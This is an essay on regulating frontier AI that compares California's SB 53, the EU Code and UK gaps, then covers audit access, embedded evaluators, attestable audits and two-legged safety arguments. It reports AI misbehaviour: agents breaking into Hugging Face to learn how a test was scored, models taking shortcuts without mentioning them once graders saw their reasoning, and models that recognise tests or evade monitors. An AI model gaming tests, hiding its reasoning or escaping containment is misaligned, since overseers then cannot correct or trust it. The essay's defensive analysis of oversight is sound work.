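None of this legally requires developers to provide evidence about hidden objectives. Whether they need such evidence depends on the argument they choose. A company that tells the AI Office its risk is acceptable because its model is trustworthy has to support that claim, while one that relies on containment has to show that the containment holds.

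### The case for process duties

Legislators have good reasons to leave the choice of method open. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench ineffective policies, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later decisions. It leaves risk management to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and lets public bodies check the companies' claims.

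A duty to use state-of-the-art methods can change as the science does, unlike a requirement to use a particular method. A law drafted in 2024, for example, might well have required evidence from sparse autoencoders, and companies would still have been producing that evidence after many specialists had lost confidence in the method.

Courts can also judge whether a company met a process duty, such as reporting an incident within 15 days. An employee who knows that a monitor was off can compare this with what the company promised in its written framework. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, but legislators removed contractors from the bill.

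Most of these laws rely on behavioural testing, which has a good record of changing decisions. Two examples are the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's correction of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests.

AI Verify, Singapore's testing scheme, shows what this approach can achieve for modest claims. A company that deploys an AI system runs a set of software tests and completes a questionnaire about its governance. The tests cover properties such as robustness and demographic bias, and another party can repeat them using only the system's outputs.

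Seth and Sankarapu consider AI Verify the best example in their survey because its claims are limited to what behavioural evidence can support. AI Verify does not cover hidden objectives or a tendency to deceive. A government that applied the same restraint to advanced AI would have more reliable evidence about fewer risks, and would need another way to address the catastrophic ones.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that many governments may have chosen process duties deliberately, as regulators in other fields do when absolute verification isn't possible. They object only in the case of catastrophic risk, where they think the laws' claims go beyond what a process can establish. This objection applies poorly to SB 53, whose stated aim is "to create more transparency". The legislature adds that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

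They also say they would reconsider if oversight bodies routinely accepted process evidence as enough to show that there was no catastrophic risk. That would be an odd reason to change their minds, since officials can accept weak evidence.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a more damaging criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, arguing that a company can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets the company define what is relevant. Many of the choices that determine a safety result are value judgements that look like technical details.

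Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, since it risks overstating a danger rather than missing one. A company that counted refusals as failures would report lower capability from the same answers, so a regulator comparing the two scores would need to know how each company had treated refusals.

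Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Companies would have to explain what they decided at each point, but could still decide as they wished. This would make it much easier to compare companies and notice unusual ones, but the Office would not learn from it whether a company had chosen well.

California's main weakness is in checking what companies claim. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives the confidential summaries, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. Companies may redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets or security. They must keep the originals for five years but have no general duty to show them to the state.

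Singer and colleagues think the law is unfinished. They want California to build up its evaluation capacity and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of them now work for organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services.

### Powers to check and to stop

The EU has gone further by empowering the European Commission, since August 2, 2026, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The Commission can also order recalls, as *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

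These powers change the comparison behind the audit gap, because Seth and Sankarapu measured access under agreements that companies could refuse. Anthropic, for example, did not let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The AI Office can now ask a company how many planted attacks its monitor missed, and then run its own tests on the model. If the Office's evaluations included access to the model's activations, it could also rerun the company's probes on new examples. It would still have to decide what level of risk to accept, and under the Code it would start from criteria that the company had written.

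The UK has no comparable legislation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The table compares seven of them with the rules in California and the EU.

| Gap in the UK | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable risk | Defines catastrophic risk, but companies set their own thresholds | Companies that sign the Code set their own criteria |
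| No legal power to gain access to models | None in SB 53 | The Commission can evaluate models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies disclose how far third parties took part | External evaluation under the Code, with exemptions |
| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Companies assess the risk and send summaries to the state | Signatories assess risk throughout development |
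| No safety evidence required before release | Summary of risk assessments by the time of release | Full risk assessment before release under the Code |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Without undue delay |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | None in SB 53 | Corrective measures and recalls |

The other three gaps concern irreversible releases, liability and protection for whistleblowers. A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so monitoring or a recall would do little to contain a fault found later. Evidence about the model would matter most in that case, although anyone with the weights can retrain it.

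The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the AI Security Institute but stresses that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that it will learn of an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The gap in controls on internal use and containment is the most relevant to control-based assurance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a law covering only released models would have applied too late. The committee wants "enforceable containment". Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets specific conditions for it, such as a maximum time to stop a model or a minimum share of sessions to monitor.

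One of the committee's wider proposals is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Under this duty, a developer could choose its own evidence and safeguards but would be answerable for the outcome. This would give it a strong reason to find out whether its monitors worked and whether its model had a hidden objective. The duty would work best for harms that a court could remedy afterwards. For a catastrophe, the government would have to set limits in advance, and the committee argues that ministers accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. In California and under the EU's Code, developers initially decide for themselves which risks are acceptable.

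## Who is able to check the evidence

Legal power to demand evidence is of little use unless someone outside the company can check that evidence. To check a deployment protocol, they need logs, network settings and lists of permissions. They also need to interview staff, who may know things the company's leaders do not, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI. They have to repeat these checks, since a protocol that held in March may have lapsed by June.

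Checking a claim about the model itself requires the weights, or some way to run experiments on them, along with training records and enough computing power to repeat the developer's analysis. A few specialists might finish this in days without meeting anyone at the company. But anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model, so a developer has more reason to withhold the weights than its logs.

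### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Evidence it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Behavioural tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Behavioural tests with better-guided attacks |
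| De facto white-box | Can run any analysis on the model through an interface, but cannot copy the weights | Probes, activation patching and finetuning |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, without relying on the developer's interface |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Checks on the protocol and on how the developer trained the model |

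The first four rows are ordered from least to most access to the model. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an auditor could have a great deal of it without any access to the model itself.

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Outside-the-box access has since grown considerably, as METR's recent work inside AI companies shows, but access to model internals has lagged behind. Seth and Sankarapu note that the audit for a hidden objective and the deception probes both depended on weights, activations and test data that independent verifiers do not have under current regulations. For now, outsiders are better placed to check a protocol than a property of the model.

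*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum because it lets an auditor try new inputs, works for any model design, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also treats the results as certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but they may not if the model recognises that it is being tested.

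To show what deeper access adds, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of the model not pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to pander in this way, though a weak classifier might miss information that is there.

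Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could write their analysis using a mock model and mock data, and the developer could then run it on the real ones. This still requires care, because some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the model's weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may leak more know-how to competitors than auditors would, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

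Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has chosen to bring embedded evaluators into its offices. These are outside assessors with nearly the same access to a developer's internal systems as an employee. Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to the idea in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development of AI. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team had started work. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with the company as evaluators.

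EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (in Ukrainian) that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. An evaluator in this position could learn in casual conversation about a skipped alert that no document request would reveal.

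METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and it decides whether something falls into a category. METR may tell the public whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

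These terms are better than the ones METR worked under for two recent publications.

| Work | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's misalignment chapter, published October 20 | The internal version of the report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration, published November 5 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
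| Work under the terms announced on October 15 | Internal tools and systems | Redact predefined categories only |

### What redaction costs

The November assessment shows how much an outsider can learn with deep access and how little of that may reach the public. METR wanted to know how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They gathered outside-the-box evidence by interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

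METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The report explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

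The public evidence leaves the size of the speed-up fairly open. The main benchmark gives a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. To understand why METR settled on about two, readers have to trust its judgement of material they cannot see. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

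Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report exposed a difference that nobody could have noticed from the public version alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a speed-up above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

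Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because publishing a method for faster AI research would help everyone move faster. But the same sensitive information is also the evidence of how fast a company's research is moving. A finding about whether a monitor covered contractors' conversations would probably need far fewer redactions. The narrower October terms may not change much for questions about research speed, since they still cover model architecture.

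Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgement at this stage. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She also thinks nobody can develop safety standards while the judgements behind them stay opaque. If she is right, a regulator who read the unredacted text in confidence could make a better decision, but other researchers still could not find mistakes in the evaluators' reasoning.

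### Independence and power

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges's main objection is that METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through a grant from a RAND Corporation programme, to Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic.

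The other objections concern size and power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time, whereas a bank cannot opt out of supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a broader concern about the industry policing itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it proposed to slow down while preparing to sell shares to the public.

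METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It judged the February risk report's evidence inadequate, disagreed with Anthropic in November over its early warning threshold, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. Gyges also wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, which rule out a veto. Still, METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Its independence would be tested more if it thought Anthropic should stop a release and Anthropic disagreed.

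The objection about power remains despite the record. A bank supervisor who finds a problem in confidential files can order the bank to fix it without making anything public. METR's only power is to publish, so redactions weaken it. Anthropic could also decline to renew the arrangement if METR publicly objected to too many redactions. Embedded evaluators of this kind give regulators useful evidence but cannot replace them.

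Legislation could give embedded evaluators the authority they lack. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies could then no longer remove the evaluators. The law would address the criticism that evaluators are too close to the company only if someone else chose and paid them. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

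The EU may be able to check this evidence sooner, because its AI Office can already demand documents and run its own evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk. An earlier workshop led to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need.

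### Testing a model without seeing it

Some checks need less trust between the parties. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to prove that a stated test ran on a stated model while the developer keeps the weights secret and the auditor keeps the questions secret. The test runs in a trusted execution environment, the isolated hardware that the pilot on refusal would also use. It works as follows:

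1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The secure environment starts up from published software and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a record of the software it has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key, and check that the software is the published version.
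3. The developer encrypts the model so that only the secure environment can open it. The auditor does the same with the test.
4. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result. It also computes a hash of the model and a hash of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would give the model a different hash.
5. The environment signs a statement that links these hashes to the result, and publishes it in a public log.

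Anyone can then confirm that the model with that hash got that result on that test. In principle, the test could include a probe that reads activations, so the method could work for mechanistic as well as behavioural evidence.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and the prototype ran about 110 times slower. At that speed, a test of a million tokens would take six days but cost $58. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold. When the paper was written, those processors could not yet work together securely, so a model had to fit on a single one.

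The signed statement does not show that the test was good. A model that behaved well because it recognised the test would still receive a valid certificate. The auditor also sees only a single result, not the model's answers, so they would not notice a strange answer that the scoring code had marked as correct.

Everyone involved must also trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. The parties could repeat the test on chips from different vendors and later decide which results to trust, but each additional type of chip adds another place where the model or the questions could leak.

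### Matching the examined model to the deployed one

Even a flawless examination applies only to the model examined, and the developer may be running a different one. Inspectors of a protocol have the same problem, because a red team's result does not carry over to a stronger model behind the same monitor.

A model's name is not enough to identify which version was checked. A certificate for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would have covered both the early version that worried SecureBio and the corrected one. Checks also go out of date. METR published its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research on November 5, but it covered the models as of July 15.

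Schnabl and colleagues would solve the problem by serving customers from a secure environment as well. When the environment loads a model, it computes the model's hash, compares it with the public log, and stops if they do not match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and the audit result. This would catch both deliberate substitution and honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A customer who received a harmful answer could also prove to a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

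Compression makes matching harder. The prototype's hardware could hold only a compressed copy of the model, so the environment also certified that the copy came from the original. But the copy scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary processor with somewhat different settings. If compression can lower a model's test score, it might also change how often the model refuses a dangerous request. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the version that customers will use.

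Few developers would accept even a fivefold overhead on all their traffic. With less overhead, an inspector could choose servers at random from the developer's list and compute the hash of the model loaded on each. Embedded evaluators could do this at short notice. The check would miss any server that the developer left off the list. The inspector could compare the list with records of the computing power that the developer owns and rents, although a small hidden deployment might not show up.

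Identical weights do not guarantee identical safety. During the eleven months when Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not cover contractors, the model's hash could have matched the approved one in every conversation. The software around a model also affects what it can do. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may underestimate what the complete agent can do.

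A certificate would have to identify the model's instructions, tools, classifiers and monitors as well as its weights. The secure environment could compute hashes of all of these, but it could not confirm that a person responds when the monitor raises an alert, so someone would still have to visit, ask questions and run drills. The regulator would also have to decide which changes require a new check. Requiring one for every edit to the model's instructions could overwhelm the few people qualified to do the checks, but a developer that could change its classifiers without a new check might soon be running a system that nobody had examined.

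## How much the two kinds of evidence add to each other

Checking both a protocol and a model takes more work than checking one of them, and few people are qualified to do either. The extra work is worthwhile if the two are unlikely to fail together.

### The joint calculation

The invented example from the start used *a* = 0.001, *b* = 0.002, a 0.02 chance that the protocol fails and a 0.05 chance that the model lacks the property. The protocol argument alone gave a bound of 0.021, and the property argument alone gave 0.052.

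With both arguments, harm can still come about in three ways. It may get past a working protocol, which has a probability of at most *a*. It may come from a model that has the property while the protocol is down, which has a probability of at most *b*. Or the protocol may have failed with a model that lacks the property, and the cautious course is again to treat harm as certain. So:

P(harm) ≤ *a* + *b* + P(the protocol fails and the model lacks the property)

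If the two failures are independent, the last term is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, and the bound is 0.004, less than a fifth of the bound from the protocol alone. The table shows what happens if the protocol is more likely to fail with a model that lacks the property.

| Chance that the protocol fails if the model lacks the property | Chance that both fail | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.001 | 0.004 |
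| 10% | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.023 |

At 40%, which is above the break-even point of 36%, the joint bound is no better than the 0.021 from the protocol alone, so the evidence about the model adds nothing. With these figures, 40% is also the worst case, because every protocol failure then happens with a model that lacks the property.

A regulator should ask where the 0.02 came from, though. If it came from experience with well-behaved models, it is weak evidence of how the protocol performs with other models. Suppose the protocol fails 2% of the time with a model that has the property and 40% of the time with one that lacks it. The overall chance of failure is then 0.039, and the protocol alone gives a bound of 0.040. The joint bound is still 0.023, so the evidence about the model is useful in this case, mainly because the protocol is weaker than the 0.02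 suggested.

### Why the failures are likely to coincide

With a well-behaved model, a protocol fails only if people make mistakes or equipment breaks. A model with bad aims also has a reason to look for weak points, so it is more likely to test the protocol.

Even a small share of deliberate attacks can greatly raise the chance of both failing. Suppose that, of the 0.02, 0.015 comes from mistakes unrelated to the model's aims and 0.005 from models that lack the property and defeat the protocol on purpose. The chance of both failing is then 0.05 × 0.015 + 0.005, or about 0.006, and the joint bound is about 0.009. Deliberate attacks cause a quarter of the protocol failures but 87% of the joint ones.

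The two lines of evidence can also share a weakness that has nothing to do with the model's aims. If a developer uses the same probe to audit a model before release and to monitor it afterwards, any form of deception the probe misses will get past both. In Anthropic's combined argument, the evidence about its models' aims and the trust in its monitors both depend on the assumption that the models lack strong covert capabilities. A rushed release could also cut short the audit and leave gaps in the monitoring.

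An AI system that monitors another may share its blind spots. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is often hard to build a guard that does not need AI to interpret the situation. They suggest guarding each such guard with a simpler or different one, until the last is a conventional system that engineers can assure in the usual way. For a language model, the last guard might be a blocked network connection or an automatic stop.

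A regulator can measure some of this dependence. The developer could train several models to have bad aims and run them under the full protocol. If the protocol didn't fail in any of 60 independent trials, the regulator could be 95% confident that such models defeat the protocol less than 5% of the time, and the joint bound would be 0.0055. Each trial would have to give the model as many opportunities to attack as a real deployment does. The result would be too optimistic if models that became misaligned by accident were better at attacking than those trained by researchers.

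### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers faced the same problem with conventional software. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, they had to justify a claim about how often the main protection system's software would fail when needed. They used an argument with two "legs", each a separate line of reasoning for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) was a first attempt at a theory of how much confidence a second leg adds. A later version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), sets out the mathematics.

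In one of their examples, each leg depends on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Even if the assumption is true, a 10% doubt remains about the claim, so one leg alone gives 81% confidence. If the two legs' assumptions are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are false, and adding the second leg raises confidence to 89.1%. If that chance is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the assumptions are always false together, confidence stays at 81%.

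These figures are based on the assumption that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would reach 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood consider that assumption perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

More evidence of the same kind helps only up to a point. If a system passes 4,603 tests without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor has a 1% doubt about that resemblance, the total doubt rises to about 2%, and no number of further tests of the same kind will bring it below 1%. The doubt about resemblance is presumably much larger for an AI model that may recognise tests.

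Bloomfield and Littlewood also explain why the assumptions behind two legs are unlikely to be independent. If engineers learned that their tests did not resemble real use, they would have reason to think they had misunderstood the system in other ways, such as in the specification they used for a mathematical proof. Similarly, if an AI developer finds that its agents have been using a message board it did not know about, a regulator should also have less confidence in what the developer says about the agents' aims.

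Independent-minded experts can share an error. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world checked one another's work and still overestimated its accuracy.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models an argument with one leg based on testing and one on mathematical verification. The testing leg relies on an "oracle" to determine whether each result is correct, and the verification leg relies on a specification of what the software should do. In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045, which is a large improvement but more than the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts. In another example, the oracle and the specification tended to be wrong together. Testing alone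 left a doubt of 0.074, and adding verification reduced it only to 0.062.

A second leg can reduce confidence even when its result is good. In an extreme example, 10,006 tests without a failure raised confidence in the system from 80% to 99.96%. Successful verification alone raised it to 96.6%, but adding verification to the tests lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. This is partly because a long run of perfect results may mean either that the system is excellent or that the oracle is missing failures. If the oracle is wrong, the specification probably is too. Littlewood and Wright accept that real experts may never hold beliefs like those assumed in this example.

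The suspicion about perfect results applies to AI monitoring. Suppose a regulator thinks a monitor has a 5% chance of being completely broken, and that a working monitor would report at least one minor incident in 90% of months. After a month with no reports, the chance that it is broken rises to about 34%. A lack of reports may therefore be a reason to worry about the protocol as well as a reason to trust the model. Planted attacks can help show whether the monitor is working, because a working monitor should report them.

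### The nuclear regulator's two legs

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still asks for two lines of evidence when a safety system depends on software, as described in its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). One is production excellence, which means showing that the supplier specified, built and tested the system to a high standard. The other is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the supplier examine the finished system.

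Both legs concern the software itself, so for AI they would both be evidence about the model. Production excellence would cover the training records, and independent confidence-building would cover an outside audit of the finished weights. The closest equivalent to a deployment protocol is a separate ONR expectation for the most important safety functions. Where a plant needs several different safety systems and one is computer-based, another should not be. The precedent therefore gives no direct support for accepting good containment in place of evidence about the model. But several of ONR's rules about how two legs should relate would suit AI:

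- Strengthening one leg may reduce what the regulator asks of the other, but "both legs need to be sound".
- If the independent checkers find a significant number of faults, correcting them is not enough. The operator must look for similar errors elsewhere in the production process, then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system.
- Where reasonably practicable, the independent checkers should use different methods from the supplier's.
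- A measure that makes up for a known weakness in production does not also count as independent confidence-building, unless the operator uses it in a suitably different way.

The last rule would prevent double counting. Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes deceives users, and adds a monitor to catch the deception. The monitor makes up for a known fault, so the developer should not also present it as independent evidence that the model is safe.

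ONR also warns inspectors about safety cases that combine many small reductions in risk. If a developer claimed that each of five weak safeguards halved the risk, the combined claim would be a 32-fold reduction. ONR would expect a claim of no more than about a tenfold reduction for comparable low-integrity systems combined, because faults in software can affect several systems at once.

ONR's numbers are harder to apply to AI. ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best rate anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, and about 46,000 tests without failure would support that figure with 99% confidence. The calculation requires tests that resemble real demands, and a nuclear engineer can design such tests from knowledge of the plant. A regulator should be very sceptical of an AI developer that claims a lower failure rate for a single AI monitor, because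 language models are far less well understood than reactor protection software.

### Monitoring depends on the model

A control argument should hold whatever the model's aims are. But many monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they work best if the model writes down what it is doing. Monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions, therefore depends partly on the model, and training can change it even if the protocol stays the same.

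Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from October 2026, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google looked for shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The graders in this run could see the model's written reasoning, so training put pressure on what the model wrote there.

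During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the graders could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that letting graders see the reasoning caused the decline.

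If the signs in the solutions rose in line with the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the beginning would have become 1,260 by the end. Those the model openly discussed would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while those it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have suggested a slight improvement, and counting words about shortcuts would have suggested a large one.

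Suppose a monitor reads only the reasoning and catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions. It would have missed about 20% of all shortcuts at the start of this training run and about 43% by the end. An inspector who checked coverage, permissions and response times would have found nothing wrong. In the joint calculation, the training would have raised *a*, the probability of harm under a working protocol, with no change to the protocol.

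The example covers one small run and one kind of misbehaviour. A monitor that also read the solutions would have done better, since Google found signs of the silent shortcuts in them. But a developer cannot always tell from finished work that something is wrong, especially if the model has hidden the problem well.

Developers may also release a model before anyone can measure the relevant ability. Cheng writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark did not yet exist. An auditor who later found such an ability would have to revise the estimate of how much the monitors miss.

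A new design could reduce monitorability too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. If important reasoning no longer appeared in the model's written reasoning, monitors would have to rely more on actions or on tools that read activations. Control-based assurance would then depend on the same tools as mechanistic assurance, and on their error rates.

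Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a framework for deciding when developers can train on a model's reasoning without seriously reducing its legibility. The company's safety researchers also test models for stealth and situational awareness, partly to find out whether a model could evade monitors on tasks that need difficult reasoning. They still think developers should prepare for losing the ability to monitor reasoning.

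On November 30, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far future systems may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would change over time and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed a first threshold or specified what evidence would pass the check. It suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to determine when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity would not show whether people could monitor the model.

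Google's result suggests one way to design the check. Testers could give the model tasks where they can recognise a shortcut from the solution alone, then record what share of its shortcuts the model mentions. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether that share was falling. Counting mentions without checking the solutions would reward the change that Google observed.

Evidence about a model also depends on the protocol. Access controls have to keep the weights unchanged after the auditor examines them, because a finding can't be relied on after even light retraining. Containment also protects the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, and a model that learned this could pass a test without having the property the test was meant to show. A single escape could therefore undermine both kinds of evidence.

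### How a regime could join them

A regulator could ask for both kinds of evidence at every stage and change the balance between them as the model moves from training to public use. The table combines existing proposals with inferences from the evidence so far, and the last column shows which entries are proposals and which are inferences.

| Stage | Evidence about the protocol | Evidence about the model | Basis |
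|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Attempts to break containment, and timed stops | A plan to measure monitorability during the run | OpenAI proposes safety documentation at this stage. The monitorability plan is an inference. |
| Before staff use the model | The monitor's miss rate on planted attacks, and a list of permissions | Monitorability of the finished model, and a search for hidden objectives | OpenAI reviews safety before each stage. The particular tests are an inference. |
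| Before customers use it | Safeguards for every group of users | An independent audit of the version that customers will use | Seth and Sankarapu propose voluntary audits with internal evidence. Requiring them is an inference. |
| Before publishing the weights | Nothing that the developer can enforce afterwards | Tests of what the model can do after hostile retraining | Inference |

The early stages depend more on the protocol because there is no finished model to examine. Embedded evaluators could check both kinds of evidence, which would help them notice when one undermined the other.

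A developer will eventually ask to relax a protocol, because monitoring is expensive and restrictions make a model less useful. ONR's approach suggests that better evidence about the model could justify this within limits. Suppose a lighter protocol would raise the chance of failure from 0.02 to 0.1, but a new audit has cut the doubt about the model from 0.05 to 0.01. If the failures were independent, the joint bound would stay at 0.004. Suppose instead that a model without the property would defeat the existing protocol 40% of the time and the lighter one 80% of the time. With the new audit, the bound would be 0.007 under the existing protocol and 0.011 under the lighter one.

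The regulator should therefore test the lighter protocol against deliberately misaligned models before allowing it. It should also require evidence that does not come from the safeguard the developer wants to remove. A year of good behaviour under a monitor is a poor reason to switch the monitor off, because the prospect of being watched may be the only reason the model behaved well. Relaxing one measure at a time would make it easier to see the effect and reverse the change. The means to stop the model should stay in place however good the other evidence becomes. These recommendations are all inferences.

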